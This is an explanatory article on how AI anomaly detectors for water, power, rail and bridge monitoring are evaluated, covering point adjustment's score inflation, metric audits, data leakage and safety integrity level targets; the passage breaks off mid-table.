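# Accuracy and Multi-Dimensional Validation of AI for Monitoring Critical Infrastructure

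## What monitoring models do and how they are usually tested

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers people or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The companies and public bodies that run these systems monitor them with sensors, cameras and inspection vehicles. For decades, most of this monitoring relied on fixed alarm limits and engineers reading charts. Some of it is now done by monitoring models, which are AI models that turn sensor readings or images into a judgment about the state of an asset or process. Developers and buyers mostly compare these models by a single headline score, such as accuracy or F1. Engineers disagree about whether such a score can justify using a model in a real plant.

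### Four monitoring tasks

Sensors in a water treatment plant record tank levels, flows, pressures and water quality every second or so, along with the position of each valve and the state of each pump. A monitoring model analyses these readings together and flags anomalies, which are departures from the normal relationships between readings or from a reading's own past pattern. Suppose the inlet valve is open and the pump that empties the tank is off, yet the level reading stays flat. The sensor may have failed, or an intruder may be feeding the control system a false value.

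Power line monitoring tracks voltage and current over milliseconds. A branch touching a conductor distorts both waveforms, and protection equipment has to disconnect the line before the fault current does damage. *EvEMTBench* (2026), an open benchmark for machine learning in power system protection, cites separate research on detecting, classifying and locating faults. Some utilities also want warning before equipment fails. The trade magazine T&D World (2025) describes AWARE, a system at Southern California Edison that looks for small waveform distortions that may indicate stressed equipment.

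Damage to a bridge usually develops slowly. Accelerometers and strain gauges record how the structure vibrates and bends under traffic. A crack or loosened joint lowers its stiffness, which shifts the frequencies at which it naturally vibrates. Temperature also shifts these frequencies, so the model has to distinguish temperature effects from damage. This work is called structural health monitoring, and Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, include it among their representative applications of AI.

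Models that monitor railway track often work from images. An inspection train photographs rails, sleepers and fasteners as it runs, and a model searches the images for defects such as a cracked rail head or a missing clip.

These examples involve three tasks. Detection means deciding whether something is wrong, classification means identifying the kind of fault, and localisation means finding where it is, which may be a kilometre mark, a patch of an image or one sensor out of fifty. A model can do well at one task and badly at another, and tests often separate them. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) test "diagnosis", by which they mean identifying the sensor channels that deviate during an anomaly. Their test supplies the start and end time of each anomaly, so a good diagnosis score applies only when something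 else has already detected the anomaly. They also caution that the identified channels may not be the root cause.

In practice, these tasks often form a chain. Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* outlines a disaster-response pipeline in which one stage finds damage in satellite and radar data, a later stage grades its severity, and a human commander receives the resulting map and report. The grading stage, however accurate, cannot grade damage that the detection stage missed.

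### Advice, automatic action and how far AI has got

The harm an error does depends heavily on how the model's output is used. A maintenance planner who receives a doubtful warning about a generator can send someone to look, but a controller that closes a valve on the same warning changes the plant before anyone has checked.

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries built this distinction into joint guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. The guidance is for owners of operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. For passive systems, which only make recommendations, the agencies suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's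 existing change-management process. They urge caution with active systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

The same guidance maps established and potential uses of AI onto the layers of an industrial control system. Close to the machinery, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or help to hold a known safe state. One layer up, in operators' supervisory systems, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and raise alerts. Across a whole site, they predict maintenance needs from stored data. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used further from the machinery, in business networks, and the agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in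 industrial control environments.

By late 2026 AI had moved well into the daily operation of critical infrastructure, though nobody seems to have a good count of its use. In *Load-Bearing*, a December study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks in the United States. They argue that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks, and they compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

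Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that in September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear". Known uses in the state include predicting outages, analysing drone footage of vegetation and, at Consolidated Edison, spotting possible equipment problems early. Most of these uses are advisory. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities across the industry use AI in similar ways, to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs have limited wider use.

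### From sensor readings to a verdict

Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, such as how unusual a reading must be before the model raises an alarm. They then calculate the published score on the test set, which should play no part in either step. Testing on this "held-out" data is meant to show whether the model has learned general patterns or only memorised its training examples.

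Where labelled examples of each fault exist, developers can use supervised learning, in which the training data carry the correct answers. For infrastructure they often lack them. Healthy operation produces data every second and real faults are rare, so many detectors train on healthy data alone. Garg and colleagues break the usual method into three modules:

1. A model receives a stretch of sensor readings and tries to reconstruct them, or to predict the next ones. The difference between the actual reading and the model's version is the error, one for each channel at each moment. A model fitted to healthy data should produce small errors on healthy data and large ones on anything unfamiliar.
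2. A scoring function rescales these errors and combines them across channels into one anomaly score per moment.
3. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Above it the moment counts as anomalous, below it as healthy.

Garg and colleagues combined ten models with four scoring functions and found that the choice of scoring function often mattered more than the choice of model. A published score therefore reflects the whole system, including the scoring function and threshold, so two teams using the same neural network could report quite different results.

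### The confusion matrix and the standard metrics

Every common score for a yes-or-no detector is calculated from four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. In an invented test of 1,000 ten-minute windows of data from a pumping station, 50 windows contain a real fault, so the base rate, the share of cases with a real fault, is 5%.

| | Model flags a fault | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
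| Fault present (50 windows) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No fault (950 windows) | 38 false positives | 912 true negatives |

If the developer lowers the threshold so that weaker signals also trigger an alarm, the model might catch 45 of the 50 faults instead of 40, but raise 95 false alarms instead of 38. The metrics below use TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
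|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows that the model gets right | (TP + TN) / all | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real faults | TP / (TP + FP) | 51.3% | 32.1% |
| Recall | Share of real faults that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Missed-detection rate | Share of real faults that the model does not flag | FN / (TP + FN) | 20.0% | 10.0% |
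| False-alarm rate | Share of normal windows that the model wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of faulty and of normal windows that the model gets right | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | 88.0% | 90.0% |

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model with high recall cannot get a high F1 if most of its alarms are false. F1 does not count true negatives. Balanced accuracy gives the 50 faulty windows as much weight as the 950 normal ones.

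In this example, the original threshold scores higher on accuracy and F1, and the lower one scores higher on balanced accuracy. All three metrics are valid, but each gives a different implicit weight to a missed fault relative to a false alarm, and the station's operator may use a weighting that matches none of them.

Two curves show how a model performs across different thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Two of its points appear in the table, 80% recall at a 4% false-alarm rate and 90% at 10%. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds.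 With random scoring, precision equals the base rate, 5% in this case, which makes this curve much more sensitive than the ROC curve to how rare faults are. An operator still has to choose a single threshold when the model goes live, and the area under either curve does not help with that choice.

### The SWaT and WADI testbeds

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) so that attack detectors could be tested without attacking a water plant in service. It is a small but real plant that produces about five gallons (19 litres) of treated water a minute. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes its six stages. Raw water enters, receives chemical doses according to its measured quality, and passes through ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis. The last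 stage distributes the treated water and flushes the ultrafiltration unit clean.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes SWaT as one of the most widely used benchmarks for the security of industrial control systems, and most studies use the 2015 recording. That recording covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days of staged attacks, with 51 sensor and actuator readings taken about once a second. *DKD-KAN* (2026) reports 395,298 normal and 54,621 attack samples in the attack period, so 12.14% of the samples from that period are attacks.

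The Water Distribution testbed, WADI, can take treated water from SWaT. It stores water in two tanks, doses it with chemicals, lifts it to elevated reservoirs and releases it to consumer tanks on a preset demand pattern, as *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes. The recording has 14 normal days and two days with attacks, and the attacks take up just under 6% of the test period. Some papers report 127 variables and others 123. The difference matches the four constant alarm channels that *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) drops before training.

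Other discrepancies matter more. Garg and colleagues put the attack share of SWaT's test data at 4.65%, far below the usual 12%. Their test set is 35,350 seconds (just under ten hours) shorter than the one in *DKD-KAN* and has almost exactly that many fewer attack samples. They evidently left out one attack, the ten-hour filtration disruption described in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*. That attack accounts for roughly 65% of all the attack seconds in SWaT, so a detector that misses it cannot get above about 35% recall when every second counts equally, even if it catches everything else. Two papers can therefore both report "F1 on SWaT" for different test data.

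In *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), the developers split SWaT data 70 to 30 for training and validation, then ran the detector on WADI without retraining it, which is a harder test than usual. But the paper reports 162,824 attack samples and 109,092 benign ones for WADI, which makes attacks the majority. By Garg and colleagues' figures, WADI's two attack days contain only about 10,000 attack seconds, and the number of normal seconds in those days is within 30 of 162,824. The most likely explanation is that the labels were reversed.

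SWaT and WADI contain few separate attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* counts 35 distinct attack segments in SWaT and 14 in WADI (other papers count up to 41 and 15). Catching one more attack on WADI raises the share caught by seven percentage points, which is easily enough to change how models rank. Researchers staged all of these attacks in a plant that was otherwise running steadily. A good result on SWaT is evidence that a model can detect those attacks in that plant, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a worn pump in a town's waterworks.

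### The claim under examination

Much of the literature on trustworthy AI starts from the claim that even a high score on held-out data is not enough to justify deployment. Kshirsagar observes that AI research aimed mainly at predictive accuracy for decades, and argues that high accuracy alone does not guarantee safe deployment. In mechanical engineering, Cunha and colleagues likewise argue that, besides predictive performance, a model needs rigorous validation, quantified uncertainty, traceability, governance and monitoring throughout its life.

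The claim is that good performance is necessary but not sufficient. Neither work suggests that a good explanation or audit trail could make up for a detector that misses half the faults. Both works are overviews, one of which grew out of a round table at a Brazilian engineering congress in 2025, so they state the position more than they test it. The evidence has to come from checks of particular models, including whether the extra checks catch problems that a better-designed performance test would have missed. The rival view is that performance, properly measured, is all that matters.

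## Why a high score can hide a poor detector

Even if performance is all that matters, infrastructure faults make it hard to measure. Faults are rare and usually last for many readings, and both facts can make a poor detector look good.

### Rare faults and false alarms

A monitoring model with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose it classifies a pump's state in one-minute windows, or 525,600 a year, and one window in 10,000 contains a fault. The model flags 52 of the year's roughly 53 faulty windows. It also flags 1% of the 525,547 normal windows, which comes to 5,255 false alarms a year, or about 14 a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

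This model's accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99%, because it would be wrong only in the 53 windows with a fault. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a survey of twenty metrics for time-series anomaly detection, advises against using accuracy at all when one class is much rarer than the other.

F1 does count false alarms, but it depends heavily on the base rate. In SWaT, the water treatment benchmark, attacks take up about 12% of the attack period. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would get very different scores there and on the pump:

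| | SWaT attack period (base rate 12.14%) | Pump over a year (base rate 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 93% | 1% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 99% |

The pump's operator can therefore learn very little from a benchmark F1 of 0.96 until someone recalculates it for the pump's own base rate. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, so it doesn't reflect the 14 false alarms a day. It can also be high when a model misses faults. For example, a grid-protection model that misses one fault in five but never trips a healthy line has a balanced accuracy of 90%.

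The example simplifies by treating every minute as a separate event. A drifting sensor might cause an hour of false alarms, which operators would handle as one problem. But real faults also last longer than a minute, so the 53 faulty minutes might be only two or three faults. Grouping minutes into events changes both numbers in the ratio and doesn't necessarily improve it.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

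Whether 5,255 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs, and on the cost of a missed fault. The expected cost per window is

b × m × C_miss + (1 − b) × f × C_false

where b is the base rate, m the missed-detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, and the two Cs are the costs of one miss and one false alarm.

Say the pump's operator can also choose a stricter threshold, which lowers recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. Each false alarm leads to a $200 inspection. The table gives the yearly totals for two possible costs of a missed fault, counting each faulty window separately.

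| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Yearly cost if a miss costs $20,000 | Yearly cost if a miss costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax threshold | 0.5 | 5,255 | $1.06 million | $1.58 million |
| Strict threshold | 10.5 | 53 | $0.22 million | $10.5 million |
| No detector | 52.6 | 0 | $1.05 million | $52.6 million |

With the cheaper miss, the strict threshold is the best choice by far, and the lax one costs slightly more than having no detector. With the dearer miss, the lax threshold wins easily. The changeover comes where the extra false alarms cost exactly as much as the extra catches save. Lowering the threshold pays if

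C_miss / C_false > ((1 − b) / b) × (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in recall)

which here is 9,999 × 0.0099 / 0.19, or about 521. A utility may not be able to put a price on a missed fault, but its engineers can probably say whether avoiding one is worth more than 500 wasted inspections.

Neither F1 nor balanced accuracy includes these costs. In the pumping-station example, F1 is higher at the strict threshold (0.57 against 0.02), while balanced accuracy is higher at the lax one (99% against 90%). When one of the two errors matters more than the other, Sørbø and Ruocco recommend a weighted version of F1 called F-beta. Its standard form is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and a β above 1 gives recall more weight. F-beta improves on F1, but β is not a cost ratio, and someone still has to choose it to suit the plant.

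The cost formula assigns the same cost to the five-thousandth false alarm as to the first, but operators may stop responding to a system whose alarms are nearly always false.

### Point adjustment

Most published scores on SWaT and WADI, its water distribution counterpart, treat each reading as a separate case. A fault that lasts twelve minutes is then about 700 cases, and a detector that raises one prompt alarm and goes quiet has missed 699 of them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*, wanted to avoid this when they tested a detector on business data from an internet company. Their solution, which later researchers called point adjustment, changes the detector's output before anyone calculates the score. They illustrate it with ten readings, taken a minute apart:

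| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm after adjustment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. The anomaly score reaches the threshold of 0.5 in minutes 1, 4, 5 and 6, so the detector flags those. Two of these four minutes are faulty, out of six faulty minutes in all. Precision is 0.50, recall 0.33 and F1 0.40.
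2. The evaluator uses the true labels to find each unbroken run of faulty minutes. There are two, minutes 3 to 5 and minutes 8 to 10.
3. If the detector flagged any minute in a run, the evaluator counts the whole run as flagged. Minute 3 becomes a true positive. The detector flagged nothing in minutes 8 to 10, so they stay missed.
4. Normal minutes stay as they were, so minutes 1 and 6 are still two false positives.
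5. Precision is now 0.60, recall 0.50 and F1 0.55.

The effect is modest here because the faults last only three readings. When an attack lasts 700 readings, one lucky alarm counts as 700 true positives, while a false alarm lasting one reading counts as only one false positive.

Garg and colleagues built a detector that ignores the sensors and gives every second of the WADI test data a random score. At its best threshold, it flagged only 0.17% of the seconds, and its point-adjusted F1 was 0.96. The strongest trained model in their study scored very slightly lower on WADI, also 0.96 after rounding. On SWaT, the random detector's lead was larger, 0.92 to 0.87.

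A detector that flags a random share q of all readings has a 1 − (1 − q)^N chance of flagging at least one reading in an event of N readings. WADI's attacks last about 710 seconds on average, so flagging 0.17% of seconds at random gives a 70% chance of hitting an attack of average length and a 95% chance of hitting the longest, which lasts 29 minutes. The detector flagged about 294 seconds in all, and about 17 of those would fall inside attacks by chance. After adjustment, those 17 hits become roughly 9,500 true positives, compared with some 277 false positives, so precision appears to be about 97%. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) had found the same problem in theory and by experiment in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*.

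*Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with seven published detectors. Random predictions scored 0.963 on SWaT with adjustment, above all seven, and 0.218 without it. The paper describes these predictions as a coin flip at every time step. But a real coin flip would flag half the normal readings and couldn't score above about 0.36 on SWaT even after adjustment, so the team presumably cut random scores at the best threshold, as Garg and colleagues did. Without adjustment, principal component analysis, a linear method more than a century old, beat all seven detectors. It scored 0.83 on SWaT against 0.81 for the best deep network, and 0.50 against 0.35 on WADI with all its sensors.

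Sarfraz and colleagues then trained plain linear models to copy the outputs of five neural networks, two published detectors and three simple networks of their own. On SWaT, the copies detected anomalies about as well as the originals. So for several years researchers seem to have ranked ever more complex networks by a score that couldn't distinguish them from noise. They add that papers often applied the adjustment without clearly saying so, and that some compared their own adjusted scores with others' unadjusted ones.

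### Does it matter only that someone caught the event?

Engineers who use point adjustment have a serious reason for it. Naito, Taguchi and colleagues at Toshiba, who developed a detector for power, water and chemical plants, argue in *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2021) that in a power plant it matters whether the system detected an anomaly, but hardly matters how often the score crossed the threshold during it. Xu and colleagues report that operators generally don't care about scores for individual readings. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports the adjusted score, on the grounds that one industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings, but it also reports two stricter measures and acknowledges that adjustment overestimates performance.

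This seems partly right, since an operator can act on one prompt alarm and doesn't need another 699. But point adjustment is inconsistent, because it credits a caught event with its full length while counting false alarms one reading at a time. If both are counted as events, the random detector on WADI caught at most 14 attacks and raised about 277 false alarms in two days, or one every ten minutes. At most 5% of its alarms were real, too few for the detector to be useful in a control room.

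Garg and colleagues proposed a composite score that keeps the engineers' idea and removes most of the distortion. It combines the share of events caught with the unadjusted precision. On WADI, the random detector scores 0.13 and their best model scores 0.53.

The defence also leaves out delay. Xu and colleagues accepted an alarm anywhere in the event only "if the delay is not too long", and they reported the average delay alongside their scores. Later users of the method mostly dropped that condition, and Garg and colleagues write that none of the works they compared against had considered early detection. Their random detector would need nearly ten minutes on average to flag an attack, and some of WADI's attacks end sooner than that.

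*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (Gim and Min, 2023) proposes a version of point adjustment that gives less credit for late detection. Gim and Min monitor online services at the Korean company Kakao, where a late alarm costs money. Their method still credits the whole event, but reduces the credit with every time step that passes before the first alarm. In two of their made-up examples, one detector responds at once and the other responds late, yet ordinary point adjustment gives both an F1 of 0.933. When credit falls by 30% per step, the prompt detector still scores 0.933, while the late one drops to 0.347.

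Their results on real data are less reassuring. On SWaT, random scoring still got 0.37 under the new measure, higher than all three trained detectors they tested. These figures are hard to interpret, however, because they report only 0.45 for random scoring under ordinary point adjustment, while other groups report more than 0.9.

Naito and colleagues' own detector had an adjusted score of 0.777 on WADI, the best of the models they compared. But random scoring reaches 0.78 on WADI in Sarfraz and colleagues' test and 0.96 in Garg and colleagues', so 0.777 is no evidence that the detector beats guessing. The precision and recall behind that score are more informative. The detector caught every attack, and its precision of 0.635 implies roughly 95 minutes of false alarms over the two days. That might be acceptable, depending on whether they came as a few long alarms or hundreds of short ones.

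### The replacement metrics

Researchers have since proposed many replacements. Kim and colleagues' PA%K credits the whole event only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. This stops most lucky hits from counting, but it also penalises a detector that raises one immediate alarm and then stops. In Gim and Min's example of such a detector, PA%K with K set to 20 gives a score of 0.222, no better than plain F1.

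Other recent papers drop the adjustment. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) recalculates the scores of two well-known detectors without it, to avoid comparing new results with inflated old ones. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. This is much easier to interpret than an F1 score, but a 1% rate gave the pump's operator 14 false alarms a day. Operators of a plant with rare faults would want to know recall at a far lower rate.

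*DQE* (2026) points out that most metrics also give the same score to one long false alarm and to several short ones of the same total length, although the short ones would send an engineer out several times.

Until recently, most of the evidence that the replacement metrics work came from the people who had proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) independently audited twelve metrics, including point-adjusted F1 as a control. The main test used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with a single anomaly, and five other benchmarks served as a check. For every series, Lyu generated 41 outputs with no skill, such as random noise, slow random drifts and regularly spaced spikes, and also ran six real detectors. Lyu called a metric "gameable" if, on at least a quarter of the series, a no-skill output reached 90% of the best real detector's score.

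With one no-skill attempt per series, none of the replacements was gameable on any benchmark. They did much worse when Lyu took the best of several attempts:

| Metric | Share of series where no skill reached 90% of the best real score: one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credits alarms for being near an anomaly in time) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
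| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

This matters because developers often train a model several times from different random starting points and publish the best run. If one attempt has an 11% chance of success, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of three independent attempts will succeed. Affiliation F1 is the most vulnerable to this because it is so lenient. Random noise typically scores 0.68, and a detector whose alarms are misplaced by four times the anomaly's length still scores close to the maximum.

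The two areas differ because they treat false alarms differently. A score that drifts slowly at random will sometimes happen to be high during a series' only anomaly, which gives it an excellent ROC area. But it is also high at many other times, and when anomalies make up a third of one percent of the readings, those false alarms keep precision close to zero.

The audit supports precision-recall measures over ROC measures, but on NAB, one of the other benchmarks, even a precision-recall measure became gameable at 41 attempts. Lyu also picked the best attempt separately for each series, whereas a developer who picks one run for a whole benchmark would gain much less. The audit did not use SWaT or WADI. Each of those two datasets contains many attacks, and a random drift is unlikely to be high during most of them, so the ROC area would probably inflate less there. This still needs to be tested.

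Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) listed nine properties that a good metric should have in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*. For example, the score should rise if a detector catches one more anomaly, catches one sooner, or raises fewer false alarms, other things being equal. They proved that none of the 37 existing metrics they checked has all nine properties. Plain F1 has three and, like every other measure that treats readings separately, cannot reflect how early an alarm came.

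How much this proves depends on whether one accepts the properties and the three assumptions behind them: that the labels are correct, that every alarm triggers a response, and that anomalies are rare and don't overlap. Wagner and colleagues' first metric, LARM, has all nine properties, but it penalises false alarms so heavily that a detector which catches every fault and raises one false alarm ranks below one that never raises an alarm. They recognised this, and their second metric, ALARM, lets users set how many false alarms one detected anomaly is worth.

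The default setting is two. For the pump, the lax threshold gives about 101 false alarms for each real one, so it would score very badly under the default even where a missed fault costs $1 million. The setting is a cost ratio, which a researcher designing a general metric can't know for a particular plant.

A buyer would learn more from three figures than from any of these scores: how many of the test events the model caught, how many separate false alarms it raised per day, and how long it took to respond, all at a threshold fixed before the test. These figures still measure performance, so the problem with point adjustment is a good reason to distrust a headline score but not a reason to test explanations or audit trails as well.

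### Data leakage

Even a well-chosen metric is misleading if the test was too easy. Data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model or the people tuning it before the test, can make a test too easy. In monitoring, leakage often happens because neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so the training data can contain near copies of the test data.

Naito and colleagues cut their SWaT training data into windows of 12 readings, moving forward one reading at a time, so each window shares 11 readings with the next. They then split the windows at random, using four-fifths for training and one-fifth for validation. Under such a split, 96% of validation windows have at least one neighbouring window, a near-copy, in the training set. The model can do well on these by memorising the near-copies, so the validation error is weak evidence of how it will handle a new day's data.

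This leak doesn't affect their published scores, because the attacks come from a separate, later recording. Splitting the attack period itself in the same way would expose the scores to it. Xu and colleagues avoided a related problem when they tested how well detectors worked with fewer fault labels. They removed the labels for whole faults at a time, because a single labelled reading reveals the labels of its neighbours and leads to overestimated performance.

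Images of the same asset can leak information between the training and test sets in the same way. Suppose an inspection drone photographs each of 500 cracks in a bridge four times, and a developer puts a random 80% of the photographs in the training set. For more than 99% of the test photographs, the training set contains another picture of the same crack. A model could score well by recognising that crack, or a stain next to it, and still fail on another bridge. Developers can avoid this by splitting images by asset and sensor data by time, with a gap of at least one window length between the training and test periods.

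Leakage can also come from choices made after looking at the test data. Naito and colleagues removed two SWaT signals and one WADI signal because, in the test period, these moved well outside their training range even when nothing was wrong. They reasoned that keeping these signals would make the evaluation incorrect. But a plant operator can't know in advance which sensors will drift, and will have to deal with the false alarms they cause.

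Sarfraz and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of sensors can greatly affect a detector's score. They tested the same methods on all 127 WADI channels and on a subset of 112 that several earlier papers had used without explaining the selection. Their crudest method, which flags any reading outside the range seen in training, had an F1 without adjustment of 0.10 on the full set and 0.47 on the subset. A graph-based neural network went from 0.35 to 0.57. Random guessing scored 0.10 on both, so a change in how common the anomalies are is unlikely to explain the increase. More likely, the subset leaves out channels whose readings drift during normal operation.

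Test labels also commonly leak into the score through the choice of threshold. Many papers, including most of those discussed here, report the score at whichever threshold did best on the test set, which can't be found without the labels. Garg and colleagues also scored their best model with a threshold that flags as many readings as there are true anomalies. Its composite score fell from 0.70 to 0.57 on SWaT, from 0.53 to 0.51 on WADI, and from 0.69 to 0.55 on average over seven datasets. Even that threshold depends on the number of anomalies to come, which no operator knows, so a threshold set in advance could do worse still.

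## How much testing a safety target would require

Even a fair test in which a detector catches every fault covers only a limited number of faults. That may be enough for a pump whose breakdown costs $20,000. Where a missed fault could kill people, engineers limit how often the protection may fail, and that limit is often far lower than any practical test can confirm.

### Safety integrity levels

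A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular danger arises, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform such functions, grades them by four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines a SIL as "a target probability of dangerous failure of a defined safety function". The target covers the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a model inside it can account for only part of the permitted probability of dangerous failure.

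The standard has two scales. For functions that work continuously or often, it sets a tolerable hazard rate, the maximum number of dangerous failures per hour. For functions that plants need at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, it limits the share of demands on which the function fails.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Loosest hourly limit, as one failure in | Failures per demand |
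|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so the two scales agree for a function that a plant needs once a year.

Engineers choose the level by analysing what could go wrong and how bad it would be. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which stops trains from taking conflicting routes, is SIL 4, and train door management is SIL 3. Such strict targets seem more reasonable for a large fleet than for a single machine. A utility that runs 500 pumping stations for 30 years accumulates 131 million hours of operation. It should expect about 131 dangerous failures at a rate of one per million hours, and about one at the loosest SIL 4 limit.

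### Comparing accuracy with an hourly rate

In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, use these levels to explain why railways keep AI out of safety-critical functions. They write that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, which is too low to meet the hazard rates that the SILs allow. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes a similar comparison between SIL targets and image classifiers. The best classifiers have an error rate of about 0.01 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, even when a correct answer anywhere in the model's top five guesses counts.

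An error rate of 0.01 per case can't be compared directly with a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Many errors are also not dangerous. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, defines the hazard as a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. A false alarm stops the train unnecessarily, which is expensive but not a hazard under this definition.

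The conversion between the units needs a demand rate, meaning how often the danger arises:

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × share of demands missed

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses the same two quantities, the permitted hourly rate and the demand rate, to work out how often a machine-learning component may be wrong. The obstacle study's target is 10⁻⁷ per hour. With invented demand rates, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles compares with it like this:

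| A train meets an obstacle once every | Hazard rate if the detector misses 1% | Share it may miss under the 10⁻⁷ target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 in 100 |

The same detector can be a thousand times too unreliable on one line and just about good enough on another. On the per-demand scale, a detector that misses between 1% and 10% of rare demands falls in the SIL 1 range. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are therefore right about the stricter levels in most settings, but an accuracy figure can't show whether a detector meets them.

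Misses also have to be counted per obstacle, or per fault, rather than per frame. A camera might photograph the same obstacle in ten successive frames, and the train is in danger only if the detector misses it in all of them. The frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the obstacle once will probably miss it again. Treating the misses as independent would turn a 1% miss rate per frame into 10⁻²⁰ per obstacle, which is far too low.

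### The rule of three

Suppose a model goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to time. After t failure-free hours, the upper bound on a constant failure rate is about 3/t per hour.

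| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 identical units |
|---|---|---|---|
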